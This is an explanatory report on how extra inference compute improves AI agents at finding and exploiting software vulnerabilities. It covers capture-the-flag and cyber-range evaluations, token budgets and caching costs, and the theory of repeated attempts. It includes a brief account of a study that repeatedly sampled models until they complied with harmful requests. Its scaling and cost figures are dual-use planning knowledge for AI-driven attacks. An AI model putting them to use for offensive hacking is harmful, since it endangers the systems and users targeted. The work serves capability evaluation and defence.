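# Returns to Inference Compute in AI Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation

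## What it means to spend more compute on finding and exploiting flaws

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone do what they should not be able to do, such as read another user's files or take over the machine. People have long searched for vulnerabilities by hand and with automatic tools, and they now also use AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools such as a command line. An agent's success depends partly on the model and partly on how much inference compute its operator pays for. Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the computing that a trained model uses when it runs, as opposed to the computing that went into training it. An operator can buy more of it at any time without waiting for a better model. Both attackers and defenders can do this, so it matters how much each gets for the money.

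### The stages of attack and defence

An attack on an organisation's computers has roughly three stages. The attacker first finds a flaw, then writes an exploit, which is a working input or program that makes use of the flaw. Many flaws never lead to a working exploit, because crashing a program is much easier than controlling it. Finally, the attacker moves from the first compromised machine through the network, collecting passwords and reaching further machines until one of them holds something valuable. Researchers test these stages with different exercises. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, an AI agent must break into a small system and recover a hidden string. In a cyber range, the agent must carry out a multi-step attack on a simulated network.

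Defenders have a counterpart to each of the attacker's stages. They can look for the flaw first, using the same models as the attacker. They then have to decide which reported flaws are real and which matter (triage), write a fix, and get it installed. If these steps fail or come too late, they can still detect the intruder inside the network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had several frontier models look for weaknesses in a copy of its own systems that had the same detection tools as the live version. Every model found something worth patching.

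Searching for flaws is the only part of the work that attackers and defenders share. When a defender finds a flaw, that protects against a given attacker only if the attacker would have found the same one, an overlap known as rediscovery.

### What happens in one attempt

An attempt is one run of an agent at a task, from a fresh start until it succeeds or is cut off. In each round, the model reads its prompt, writes a response and calls a tool. The tool's output is added to the history, and the model reads the whole history again in the next round. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang et al., 2026) describes this loop for ordinary programming agents, and hacking agents work the same way.

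*Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu and Chen, 2026) labelled every step of 200 runs by four agents on tasks from CyberGym, a collection of real flaws in open-source C and C++ projects. Each agent received a program's source code and the point where outside input enters, and had to build an input that made the program crash. Locating and understanding code took 43.1% of all tokens, the units of text that a model reads or writes and that providers bill by. Reasoning about the flaw and how to trigger it took 17.3%. But reasoning accounted for 40.3% of failures, while locating and understanding code accounted for 28.4%.

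Because the model re-reads the whole history each round, token counts grow faster than the amount of work done. If each round adds 2,000 tokens, the transcript is 200,000 tokens long after 100 rounds, but the model has read about 10 million tokens in all (2,000, then 4,000, then 6,000 and so on). This is why input tokens outnumbered output tokens by roughly ten to one in the hacking runs of *CyberEvolver* (2026).

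A token budget is the most tokens a run may use before the tester stops it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts input, output and reasoning tokens together, so a budget of 10 million leaves far fewer than 10 million tokens for reasoning. A run that reaches the limit counts as a failure, however close it was to finishing. One of AISI's cyber ranges, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens. A test capped at 10 million would have failed every model, without showing which ones could have finished with more tokens.

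A second limit is the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The smallest window among the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested was 200,000 tokens. The imaginary run above would fill it at round 100 and stop after using 10 million tokens, even with a budget of 50 million. Context compaction lets a run continue past this point. AISI's *Compaction*, part of the manual for its testing software, lists several methods, including one in which a model summarizes the message history. McFadyen and colleagues replace the earlier turns with such a summary when the context passes 130,000 tokens. Under that rule, the imaginary run could continue for about 750 rounds before it had used 50 million tokens.

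Shortening the history can remove details that the agent later needs. Of the four agents that Lu and Chen studied, the two that simply cut off old history did worst. They suspect a connection but say they cannot isolate it from their totals.

### Four ways to spend more

The operator can allow **longer attempts**, which AISI calls serial spending. The budget goes into one long run, in which the agent can explore, notice mistakes and repair them, but it also carries earlier mistakes forward. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security firm Irregular, AISI expects that past some point extra rounds only prolong runs in which the model has already made a fatal error.

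Alternatively, the operator can spend compute on **more attempts**, starting the task afresh several times in parallel, since any one attempt may succeed. This helps because the same agent acts differently each time it tries the same task. Bai and colleagues ran each programming problem four times per model, and the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the least expensive. The more expensive runs were hardly more accurate, but this is weaker evidence against long attempts than it seems, because the agents decided when to stop, and an agent that is stuck goes on longer. The next section explains the theory of how success should increase with the number of attempts.

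A third option is **more reasoning per step**. Providers offer this as an effort setting, but implement it in different ways. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) explains that some models take an effort keyword in their instructions, while others have their reasoning interrupted at a limit or were trained with a penalty for long answers. Higher effort can also lengthen the whole attempt by adding turns. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that on one test of agents, higher effort lengthened the reasoning within each turn but left the number of turns almost unchanged. On a set of programming tasks, the number of turns increased as well.

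Last, the operator can use **a more expensive model**. This may not increase the number of tokens used, since a stronger model sometimes needs fewer steps.

The scaffold, the software around the model, also affects how much a given budget achieves. Two of Lu and Chen's agents used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but one crashed its target in all ten tasks for $8.58, while the other did so in only five for $49.34. The cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, was $0.86 for the first and $9.87 for the second. Each agent tried each task only once, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but a gap this large suggests that extra spending doesn't always add useful search.

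### Why tokens, dollars, turns and operations disagree

Testers cap runs by turns, tokens, time or money, and a ranking by one measure may not hold under another. A turn may contain a one-line command or several pages of reasoning. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) reports that DeepSeek v4 Flash made about 145 tool calls per hacking challenge, roughly seven times as many as GPT-5.5, which made about 21. But DeepSeek v4 Flash cost only a quarter more per solved challenge, at $1.45 compared with $1.16.

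The most physical measure of compute would be the number of operations the chips perform. But larger models perform more operations per token, and providers seldom publish model sizes, so outsiders mostly cannot count the operations. Tokens are easy to count, but a token count doesn't account for model size. Operators care about dollars, but the amount spent depends on price lists and discounts as well as on compute.

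The biggest discount comes from prompt caching. The provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt and reuses it when the next request begins with the same text. An agent's history changes only by adding text at the end, so nearly everything the agent re-reads qualifies. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a cached token costs a tenth of the ordinary input price on most of the company's models, a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.1. Storing new text for the standard five minutes costs 25% more than ordinary input.

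The table applies those prices to a hypothetical run that reads 10 million tokens and writes 100,000. The last column assumes that 95% of the input comes from the cache and includes the cost of storing the other 5%.

| Model | Input, per million | Cached input, per million | Output, per million | Whole run, no caching | Whole run, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10.00 | $0.25 | $50.00 | $105.00 | $13.63 |
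| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $42.00 | $6.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $21.00 | $3.20 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $1.05 | $0.21 |

The same number of tokens can cost anywhere from 21 cents to $105. Within one model, caching alone changes the cost by a factor of five to eight. Caching saves less when the agent writes more. At one output token for every ten input tokens, it would cut the cost of the run on Claude Opus 5.5 only from $60 to about $24. Anthropic's cache also expires after five minutes by default unless a new request refreshes it. If an agent waits ten minutes for a test program to finish, the operator pays to store its history again, unless they have bought the more expensive one-hour cache.

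Price lists also change. In Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 have the same prices for fresh input and output, but a million cached tokens cost $1.00 on the older model and $0.25 on the newer. A dollar figure for an attack should therefore come with the date, the model and details of any caching. AISI's runs under a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so any run that used the full allowance cost less than $1.20 per million tokens. The list price for uncached input on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from about that time, is $5 per million.

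### Why hacking suits search

Extra attempts help little unless someone can tell which ones succeeded. In much of hacking, software can check this, as when it tests whether the string submitted in a capture-the-flag task is correct. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) explains that a CyberGym task counts as solved when the agent's input crashes the flawed version of a program but not the repaired version. An automatic check that tells the agent whether it has succeeded is called an oracle. Under the instructions in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), the agent comes close to having one, because it may submit as many trial inputs as it likes and learns each time whether the program crashed. In 38 of Lu and Chen's 200 runs, there was no sign that the agent ever received such a result, and all 38 failed.

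The check is imperfect even here. The agent sees the crash but not the repaired version, so it can't tell from the crash alone whether it triggered the target flaw or another one. One agent in Lu and Chen's study crashed eight of ten programs, but only five of those results passed the comparison with the repaired version. Someone who only wants to break in may find a different flaw just as useful.

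AISI thinks compute helps most where agents can check their own work, and cites medicine as a contrast. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, McFadyen and colleagues raised the token budget from 16,000 to 10 million and scores rose by about 0.3 points. This small gain is consistent with AISI's explanation, but they note that the grading, the scaffold or gaps in the models' medical knowledge could also be responsible.

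Some stages of an attack lack such a check. An attacker with a private copy of a program can test an exploit on it as often as they like, but inside someone else's network each failed attempt may set off an alarm. Some of the defender's work also lacks a check. A fix has to stop the crash and leave everything else working, and it is much harder to confirm by machine that everything else still works.

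### Return curves and exchange ratios

In a large building with a few unlocked windows, a thief trying the windows or a caretaker locking them will probably find several open in the first hour and perhaps one in the fifth. A return curve plots the chance of having found an open window against the hours spent searching. For AI agents, the curve plots success against compute. AISI found its hacking results to be roughly log-linear, meaning that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Each doubling requires as many additional tokens as the entire budget before it, and the pattern must eventually end because success cannot exceed 100%.

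A curve over many tasks can rise because the agent succeeds more often at tasks it could already do, or because it solves new ones. Solving new tasks extends its reach, which is the share of tasks a model can solve at all within the budgets tested.

The exchange ratio is the amount of defender compute needed to offset one unit of attacker compute and keep the chance of a successful attack the same. In the burglary example, if the thief stays an hour longer and the caretaker needs two extra hours to bring the chance of a burglary back to what it was, the exchange ratio is two.

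Whether attack and defence share a return curve is an open question, and the answer may differ from stage to stage. There is good reason to expect the same curve for finding flaws, since both sides are doing the same task. Kassianik and colleagues compared two different tasks, solving hacking challenges and investigating a past break-in from its logs. They used one agent design for both, changed only the tools, and measured spending in dollars. Success at hacking kept rising with spending, but success at investigation mostly did not. Even if attack and defence shared a curve, the exchange ratio would not necessarily be one, because an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to address every flaw the attacker might try. The defender does, however, have the advantage of knowing how the system is designed.

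## How success should rise with attempts, in theory

An agent that solves a task in 5% of its attempts fails in the other 95%. If the attempts are independent, two in a row both fail 95% × 95%, or about 90%, of the time. More generally, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a probability p of 5% of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 40% after ten attempts, 72% after 25 and 95% after 59. At first this chance grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts. It reaches about 63% after 1/p attempts (here, 20) and then levels off toward 100%.

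An operator who stops at the first success needs 1/p attempts on average. If N is that average, then N = 1 + (1 − p)N, because the operator always makes one attempt and with probability 1 − p is then back at the start. Solving for N gives 1/p. If an attempt costs c, the expected cost per success is c/p. At $2 an attempt and a 5% chance of success, that is $40, but the actual cost varies a lot. About 36% of the time, the first 20 attempts, which cost $40, all fail, and an operator who wants a 95% chance of at least one success has to budget $118.

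The cost c/p doesn't depend on how many attempts have already failed. If p really is 5%, the fiftieth attempt costs the same as the first and is just as likely to succeed. Diminishing returns arise because tasks differ in difficulty and the operator doesn't know in advance which ones are hard.

### Why unequal tasks give a log-linear curve

The table below uses a large hypothetical set of tasks whose success rates per attempt are spread evenly on a log scale from 1 in 10,000 to 1, so as many tasks fall between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 as between 1 in 10 and 1. It shows the formula's results for four of these tasks and the average over the whole set.

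| Chance per attempt | After 1 attempt | After 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Average of all tasks | 11% | 32% | 56% | 80% | 98% |

The success rate on each task rises from 10% to 90% when the number of attempts increases 22-fold. The average success rate across tasks takes about 3,000 attempts to rise from 11% to 90%, rising in nearly equal steps for most of that range.

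After k attempts, the agent has probably solved the tasks whose success rate is well above 1/k and probably not those well below it. Doubling the attempts moves this boundary to tasks with half the success rate. The range from 1 to 1 in 10,000 contains 13.3 halvings. With tasks spread evenly across them, each halving contains about 7.5% of the tasks, so each doubling of attempts raises the average share of tasks solved by about 7.5 percentage points. In the middle of the range, this average is close to (ln k + 0.58) / ln 10,000. The curve flattens near the top because few unsolved tasks remain.

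A log-linear curve therefore depends on the mix of tasks. If many tasks had per-attempt success rates near 1 in 100, the curve would be steep around 100 attempts and flatter elsewhere. If per-attempt success rates were spread evenly on a linear scale from 0 to 1, the average chance of at least one success in k attempts would be k/(k + 1), which is 91% for ten attempts.

In a set of tasks of mixed difficulty, each failure is evidence that the task is hard. A first attempt at a random task from the example succeeds 11% of the time. After ten failures on the same task, the next attempt has about a 1.4% chance of success, and after 100 failures about 0.24%. Someone who would accept success on any task should therefore move on to fresh ones. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) uses this in a method called Reset and Discard, which reallocates attempts across problems so that a fixed budget solves more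 of them. An attacker who needs to get into one particular organisation has fewer fresh tasks to try.

### Tests on mathematics and programming problems

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of repeated attempts. It gave models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each mathematics or competitive programming problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of one set of programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000.

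Their test closest to hacking used SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports that an agent resolves by editing code. Each attempt was a full agent run with many turns. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% of the reports with one attempt, 29.6% with five and 56% with 250. If every report had been equally hard, with a 15.9% chance per attempt, five attempts would have resolved 58%. The share resolved rose by an average of 5.9 percentage points per doubling of attempts from one to five, and 4.7 per doubling from five to 250, so the curve was close to log-linear.

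Several attempts with a cheaper model could also resolve more reports than one attempt with a more expensive model, for less money. At the prices of the time, five attempts per report with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 for the whole set, or about 12 cents per resolved report. One attempt per report with Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved slightly fewer (26.7%) and cost about 64 cents per resolved report.

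Brown and colleagues fitted many of their curves with a power law, −log(success rate) ≈ a·k^(−b), where k is the number of attempts. When few tasks remain unsolved, −log(success rate) is almost equal to the failure rate, so each doubling of attempts removes a fixed fraction of the remaining failures. If b = 0.3, that fraction is 19%. The fit was loose on some tests, most clearly on formal mathematical proofs.

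This result was puzzling because, under the formula for a single task, failures fall exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data on 128 mathematics problems, along with data from a separate experiment that made repeated attempts to get AI models to comply with 159 harmful requests. Failures fell exponentially on every problem and request. The power law appeared only in the average, because a few very hard tasks stayed unsolved for many attempts.

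They also proved which mixes of tasks have this effect. The average follows a power law with exponent b if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). If success rates are spread evenly on an ordinary scale, b = 1. As b approaches zero, the density approaches the even log-scale spread in the example above. That spread must stop at some lowest success rate, and once the number of attempts is well above the reciprocal of that rate, failures fall exponentially again. One model in the harmful-request experiment, Llama 3 8B, behaved this way. Every request succeeded within the budget, so no group of very hard requests slowed the decline.

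Schaeffer and colleagues used this to forecast the curve from fewer attempts, by fitting a distribution to the single-attempt success rates and calculating the rest of the curve from the formula. On synthetic data, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the curve. But 100 attempts per task are too few to distinguish a success rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000, so the forecast for large budgets depends on the shape assumed for the distribution at these low rates.

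They suspect that the pattern arises partly because benchmark builders choose problems with a range of difficulties, and partly because researchers prefer to publish striking curves. Neither explanation would apply to flaws that programmers introduced by accident.

### The cost of new flaws in fuzzing

Fuzzing is automated testing that feeds a program huge numbers of random or randomly altered inputs and records which ones crash it. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied how fuzzing results grow with computing power, using two popular fuzzers and almost 300 open-source programs. They proposed three empirical laws. Finding the same known bugs in half the time takes twice as many machines. Finding each additional new bug in a given time takes exponentially more machines. The chance of finding a particular bug grows roughly in proportion to the number of machines at first, then levels off.

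The formula for repeated attempts explains all three. If a random input triggers bug i with probability p_i, the expected number of bugs found after n inputs is the sum of 1 − (1 − p_i)^n over all the bugs. For one bug, the chance of finding it rises almost in proportion to n until it nears 63%. If many bugs differ widely in rarity, the expected total rises by a roughly constant amount each time n doubles. In a simulation, Böhme and Falk spread the discovery chances evenly on a log scale, from 1 down to about 1 in 4 billion. The curve was steep with one bug but close to a straight line on a log axis with 1,000 bugs. The law about new bugs fails if only one bug exists or all bugs are equally easy to find.

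The evidence that the effort needed to find new bugs grows exponentially is fairly good. On 25 programs that each contained a known vulnerability, a straight line on a log axis explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the number of vulnerabilities found. On three of six other programs, a measure of the fuzzer's progress grew even more slowly than a log-linear trend.

The claim about finding known bugs faster has weaker support. Böhme and Falk estimated that 512 machines would need less than a minute for what took one machine five hours and 40 minutes. They didn't run 512 machines, but divided the recorded times by 512, assuming that machines share discoveries instantly and without overhead. When they ran 32 fuzzers in parallel, sharing made a large difference. Without it, fuzzers that learn from which code their inputs reach scaled little better than fuzzers that ignore this information.

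A language-model agent reads code and reasons about it, so the bugs it finds easily may differ from those a fuzzer finds easily. Böhme and Falk quote a practitioner as saying that the difficulty of a bug isn't fixed, since better tools can reduce the effort of finding it by orders of magnitude. In the formula, a tool that makes every rare bug ten times as likely to turn up per attempt has the same effect as ten times as many attempts, so the curve moves sideways without changing shape. Brown and colleagues saw a similar pattern within families of language models, where the curves for stronger and weaker models had about the same slope and differed mainly in where they began to rise. This makes it plausible that AI agents also need exponentially more attempts to keep finding new flaws, but the fuzzing data alone can't establish it.

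### One long attempt or many short ones

With 50 million tokens, an operator can run one attempt of that length or 25 attempts of 2 million. In a hypothetical example from AISI, a model succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. Whether the 25 short attempts are the better choice depends on how the 5% success rate is spread across tasks.

If each short attempt has a 5% chance of solving any given task, 25 short attempts succeed 72% of the time, and the single long attempt is a poor use of the money. But the success rate would also be 5% if short attempts always solved one task in twenty and never solved the rest. Then 25 short attempts would still solve only 5% of tasks, and the long attempt would solve six times as many. In an intermediate case, short attempts can solve some share of tasks, all equally hard, and can never solve the others. The two strategies then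 solve the same number of tasks when that share is about 30%.

The operator can't tell from the tokens used per success whether every task has a 5% chance of success on each short attempt, or one task in twenty always succeeds and the rest always fail. If every attempt uses its full allowance, short attempts use 2 million / 5% = 40 million tokens per success in both cases, against 167 million for long attempts. In the second case, though, repeated short attempts only solve the same tasks again. Making two short attempts at each task would distinguish the cases, because both attempts would succeed on 0.25% of tasks in the first case and 5% in the second.

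Very short attempts rarely succeed and very long ones mostly prolong failed runs, so AISI expects the cost per success to fall and then rise as attempts get longer. The cost per success is lowest at the length where making attempts 1% longer also raises the success rate by 1% of its current value. On a log-linear curve, this happens when the success rate is about 1.44 times the gain per doubling. A log-linear curve through AISI's two figures gains 5.4 points per doubling, so the cost per success would be lowest at a success rate of 7.8%, with attempts of about 2.9 million tokens. This is the right length only if all tasks share the same curve. A task that always needs at least 10 million tokens can't be solved in attempts of 2.9 million, no matter how often the agent restarts.

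*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) proves that no cutoff for restarting an attempt is best in general. For any fixed cutoff shorter than the budget, a single uninterrupted attempt does better under some patterns of completion times. If the budget allows at least two full attempts of that length, restarting does better under other patterns. Restarting is better when a fresh attempt is more likely than the current one to succeed within the remaining budget.

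McFadyen and colleagues tested the trade-off on five benchmarks outside hacking. They compared one long attempt with ten attempts, each a tenth as long, and counted the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. HealthBench grades answers on a scale, so they split its scores into pass and fail at the median, 0.38. The table gives the average success rate at the largest budget tested.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten short attempts become better |
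|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Restarting helped most on the two benchmarks where the agent only answers questions. On the others, the agent uses tools in an environment that changes as it acts, as in hacking. There, restarting helped only when each short attempt had hundreds of thousands or millions of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models gained less from restarting. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, although that test had only twelve tasks.

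Two studies of programming agents suggest why restarting can help less than expected. In *Continue or Restart?* (2026), agents had 75,000 tokens in all, and a monitor could abandon an attempt after 20,000. Letting the original attempt continue solved more tasks at lower cost than restarting in all 56 configurations, because a restarted agent had to explore the code again. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) also restarted attempts that looked likely to fail. Restarting from nothing raised the success rate of the model Qwen3.6-27B only from 66.6% to 66.8%. When the restarted agent could see the code changes from the abandoned attempt, and was free to ignore them, success rose to 71.8%. These budgets are far smaller than AISI's 50 million tokens, so the results may not carry over to long hacking runs, where exploring the code again would use a smaller share of the budget.

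### Where the formulas break down

**Attempts may not be independent.** If every attempt at a task starts from the same model, prompt and target, and only chance differs, the formula is exact for that task. Attempts can still look correlated across a set of tasks, because a failure suggests that the task is hard. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) therefore treats the attempts at one problem as a cluster. If ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same problem, n attempts give as much information about average performance as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at 0.2, 25 attempts are equivalent to about four independent ones. In AISI's example, ρ is 0 if every task has a 5% chance of success and 1 if the same tasks always succeed.

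Attempts at one task also become dependent when they share notes or a plan. A mistake in the shared material can then make them all fail, so the real chance of success is lower than the formula gives. Sharing can also help, as the carried-over code changes did for the programming agents.

**There may be no oracle.** The formula gives the chance that at least one attempt is correct, but the operator still has to find that attempt. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of a set of mathematics problems with 100 attempts at each, and for 98.4% with 10,000. When Brown and colleagues had to pick one answer by majority vote or with a scoring model, the method that improved most over the same range went from 40.5% to 41.4%. A majority vote cannot select a correct answer that appears only once in 1,000 attempts. The two benchmarks in the table that gained most from restarting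 have the same problem, since a language model graded them and no simple program can identify the right answer.

More attempts at finding flaws also produce more false alarms. Suppose an agent finds a real flaw in one of every 1,000 attempts and reports a false one in 5% of attempts. On average, 1,000 attempts then produce one real report and 50 false ones, and someone has to check all 51.

Faulty automatic checks can also distort the curve. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. Given enough attempts, a wrong solution may pass such a test by luck. When they left these problems out, the results were similar.

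**Some tasks may have p = 0.** All eight models in the small Pythia family failed every competitive programming problem that Brown and colleagues gave them, even with 10,000 attempts at each. That many failures can't show that p is exactly zero, only that it is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. For an operator with a limited budget, a p that low is hardly different from zero.

Impossible tasks put a ceiling on the return curve, and the early part of the curve doesn't show where that ceiling is. If 30% of the tasks in the log-scale example were impossible, the average success rates would be 8%, 22%, 39% and 56% after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts. The curve would still look log-linear, rising about 5 percentage points with each doubling of attempts, but it would never exceed 70%. A set of harder but solvable tasks could produce nearly the same figures up to 1,000 attempts and then continue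 towards 100%.

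## Token budgets tested on hacking challenges and simulated networks

Until late 2025, larger token budgets mostly made failed hacking runs more expensive, because agents lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from mistakes. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular reported that this had changed. Each tested models released before and during November 2025 on part of its private collection of hacking tasks, with much higher limits than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI used context compaction for long runs, and Irregular took a similar approach.

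Both older and newer models did better with the larger budgets, but the newer ones gained more. AISI and Irregular concluded that recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers usually allowed.

### Capture-the-flag tasks up to 50 million tokens

About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved with a budget of 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. That increase is 2.3 doublings, so each doubling added about 3.5% of the tasks. This estimate is based on a small number of tasks, five or six if AISI used about 70 in total, as it did in related work.

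Repeated attempts can produce a log-linear curve like AISI's, but AISI lengthened single attempts instead. Longer attempts would produce such a curve only if tasks differ widely in how many tokens they take. AISI later found evidence that they do, described below in the part on task length.

In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues published more detailed curves for ten models, from OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). Each model attempted each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks five times, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. McFadyen and colleagues reused data from AISI's earlier evaluations, including the March work, so their curves do not independently confirm it. Irregular's tasks are a separate check, although Irregular counted turns rather than tokens.

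To test whether a curve had flattened, they compared the success rate y at the full budget with the rate at half the budget:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2.

Here g is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling. Growth counted as weak if g was below 1. At 50 million tokens, g was above 1 for all ten models.

However, this threshold is low. One point per tenfold increase is only 0.3 points per doubling, and each model made 355 attempts, so a model exceeds the threshold if just two attempts succeed between 25 and 50 million tokens. The result shows that extra compute still helped every model a little, but a model could exceed the threshold and still be close to its limit.

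There is stronger evidence that newer models make better use of large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues ranked the ten models by release date, by success at 50 million tokens, and by how steeply success rose once a model had begun to solve tasks. The rankings by success and by steepness each had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by date, where 1 means perfect agreement. Newer models solved harder tasks, solved them more consistently, and often needed fewer tokens. In July, AISI added that the latest models scored even higher with budgets above 100 million tokens.

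### Weaker returns in software repair and medicine

McFadyen and colleagues found much smaller gains on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents repair or extend real software. Raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 percentage points on average. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens.

The comparison with hacking somewhat understates how much larger token budgets improve performance on SWE-Bench Pro. Testers already give agents on that benchmark up to about 16 million tokens, so most of the gain comes below the range that McFadyen and colleagues compared. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% across SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench.

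Few of the SWE-Bench Pro runs used the extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run if another model judged that the agent had submitted essentially the same answer at least three times in a row. Among runs in which the agent learned whether each answer was correct, 68.7% succeeded, 31.0% ended because the agent repeated itself, and 0.3% reached the limit of 30 million tokens. Raising the limit would not have helped the runs that ended before reaching it. On TerminalBench, 13.2% of runs with the same feedback used their whole budget of 10 million tokens, and success was still rising for all six models.

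The SWE-Bench Pro results therefore complicate AISI's suggestion that compute helps most where agents can check their own work. Agents can run the code they edit, yet these agents tended to settle on an answer and keep it. This may be because an agent's own tests can miss requirements that the official tests cover, whereas an agent that recovers a flag usually knows it has the right one. If so, defenders may gain less from long runs when they write fixes than when they look for flaws.

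Agents also benefited from revising their answers on HealthBench. Allowing several answers raised the share of passing runs by 14.2 percentage points, and 90% of this gain came within the first three answers. McFadyen and colleagues counted the best answer in each run, which is generous because agents in many runs later replaced a good answer with a worse one.

### When longer runs cost more per success

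AISI and Irregular each calculated the cost per success at different budgets for a subset of difficult tasks. In both analyses, the cost fell at first and then rose, as AISI had expected.

Raising the token limit can increase both the success rate and the average number of tokens used per success. Suppose that 100 runs with a limit of 25 million tokens produce 20 successes, which use 10 million tokens each, and that the other 80 runs fail after using all 25 million. The total is 2.2 billion tokens, or 110 million per success. If a limit of 50 million lets five more runs succeed at 40 million tokens each, and the remaining 75 fail after using all 50 million, the total is 4.15 billion, or 166 million per success. The higher limit adds 390 million tokens to the total for each additional success.

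An attacker who needs one particular target may still need the larger token budget, if that target is among those that take 40 million tokens. The same applies to a defender who has to secure one particular program.

Irregular's runs, like AISI's, were cheap. They averaged less than $1 on easier tasks and up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, though a few of the hardest approached $100. The costs add up because testers need many tasks and several attempts at each. AISI warns that its samples were too small to measure success rates precisely and that the curves could shift with more data. The cost per success on difficult tasks is especially uncertain, because one or two more successes can change it a great deal.

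The choice of model can affect the cost more than the choice of budget. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares pairs of models on tasks that both solved on every attempt. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. The gap was smaller between Claude Opus 4.6, at $15.17, and the open-weight model GLM-5.2, at $6.12. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, although AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers. They also leave out tasks that only one model could solve reliably, where a low price per token may be of no use.

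### Longer tasks need more tokens

In its July 2026 analysis, AISI compared the time a skilled person would need for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. It did this for 78 capture-the-flag tasks and for 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. In both sets, tokens rose roughly as a power of human time:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^a, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0.

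An agent therefore needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens for a task that takes a person twice as long. This scaling can explain the log-linear curve if the tasks in a test are spread evenly on a log scale of human time.

AISI also estimates roughly that an agent uses thousands of tokens on work that takes a human a minute, millions on an hour of work and billions on a week. These estimates rise faster than the fitted curve. If an hour of work takes 5 million tokens, an exponent of 1.0 implies about 83,000 tokens for a minute and 200 million for a 40-hour week. The fitted exponent is more reliable than the rough estimates within the range of tasks AISI tested, but neither is reliable far beyond that range.

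The fit probably underestimates how many tokens long tasks need. It includes only tasks that some agent solved, so it omits those that need more tokens than AISI allowed. Using the successful run with the fewest tokens also favours lucky runs. The human times are uncertain too, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of its hacking tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

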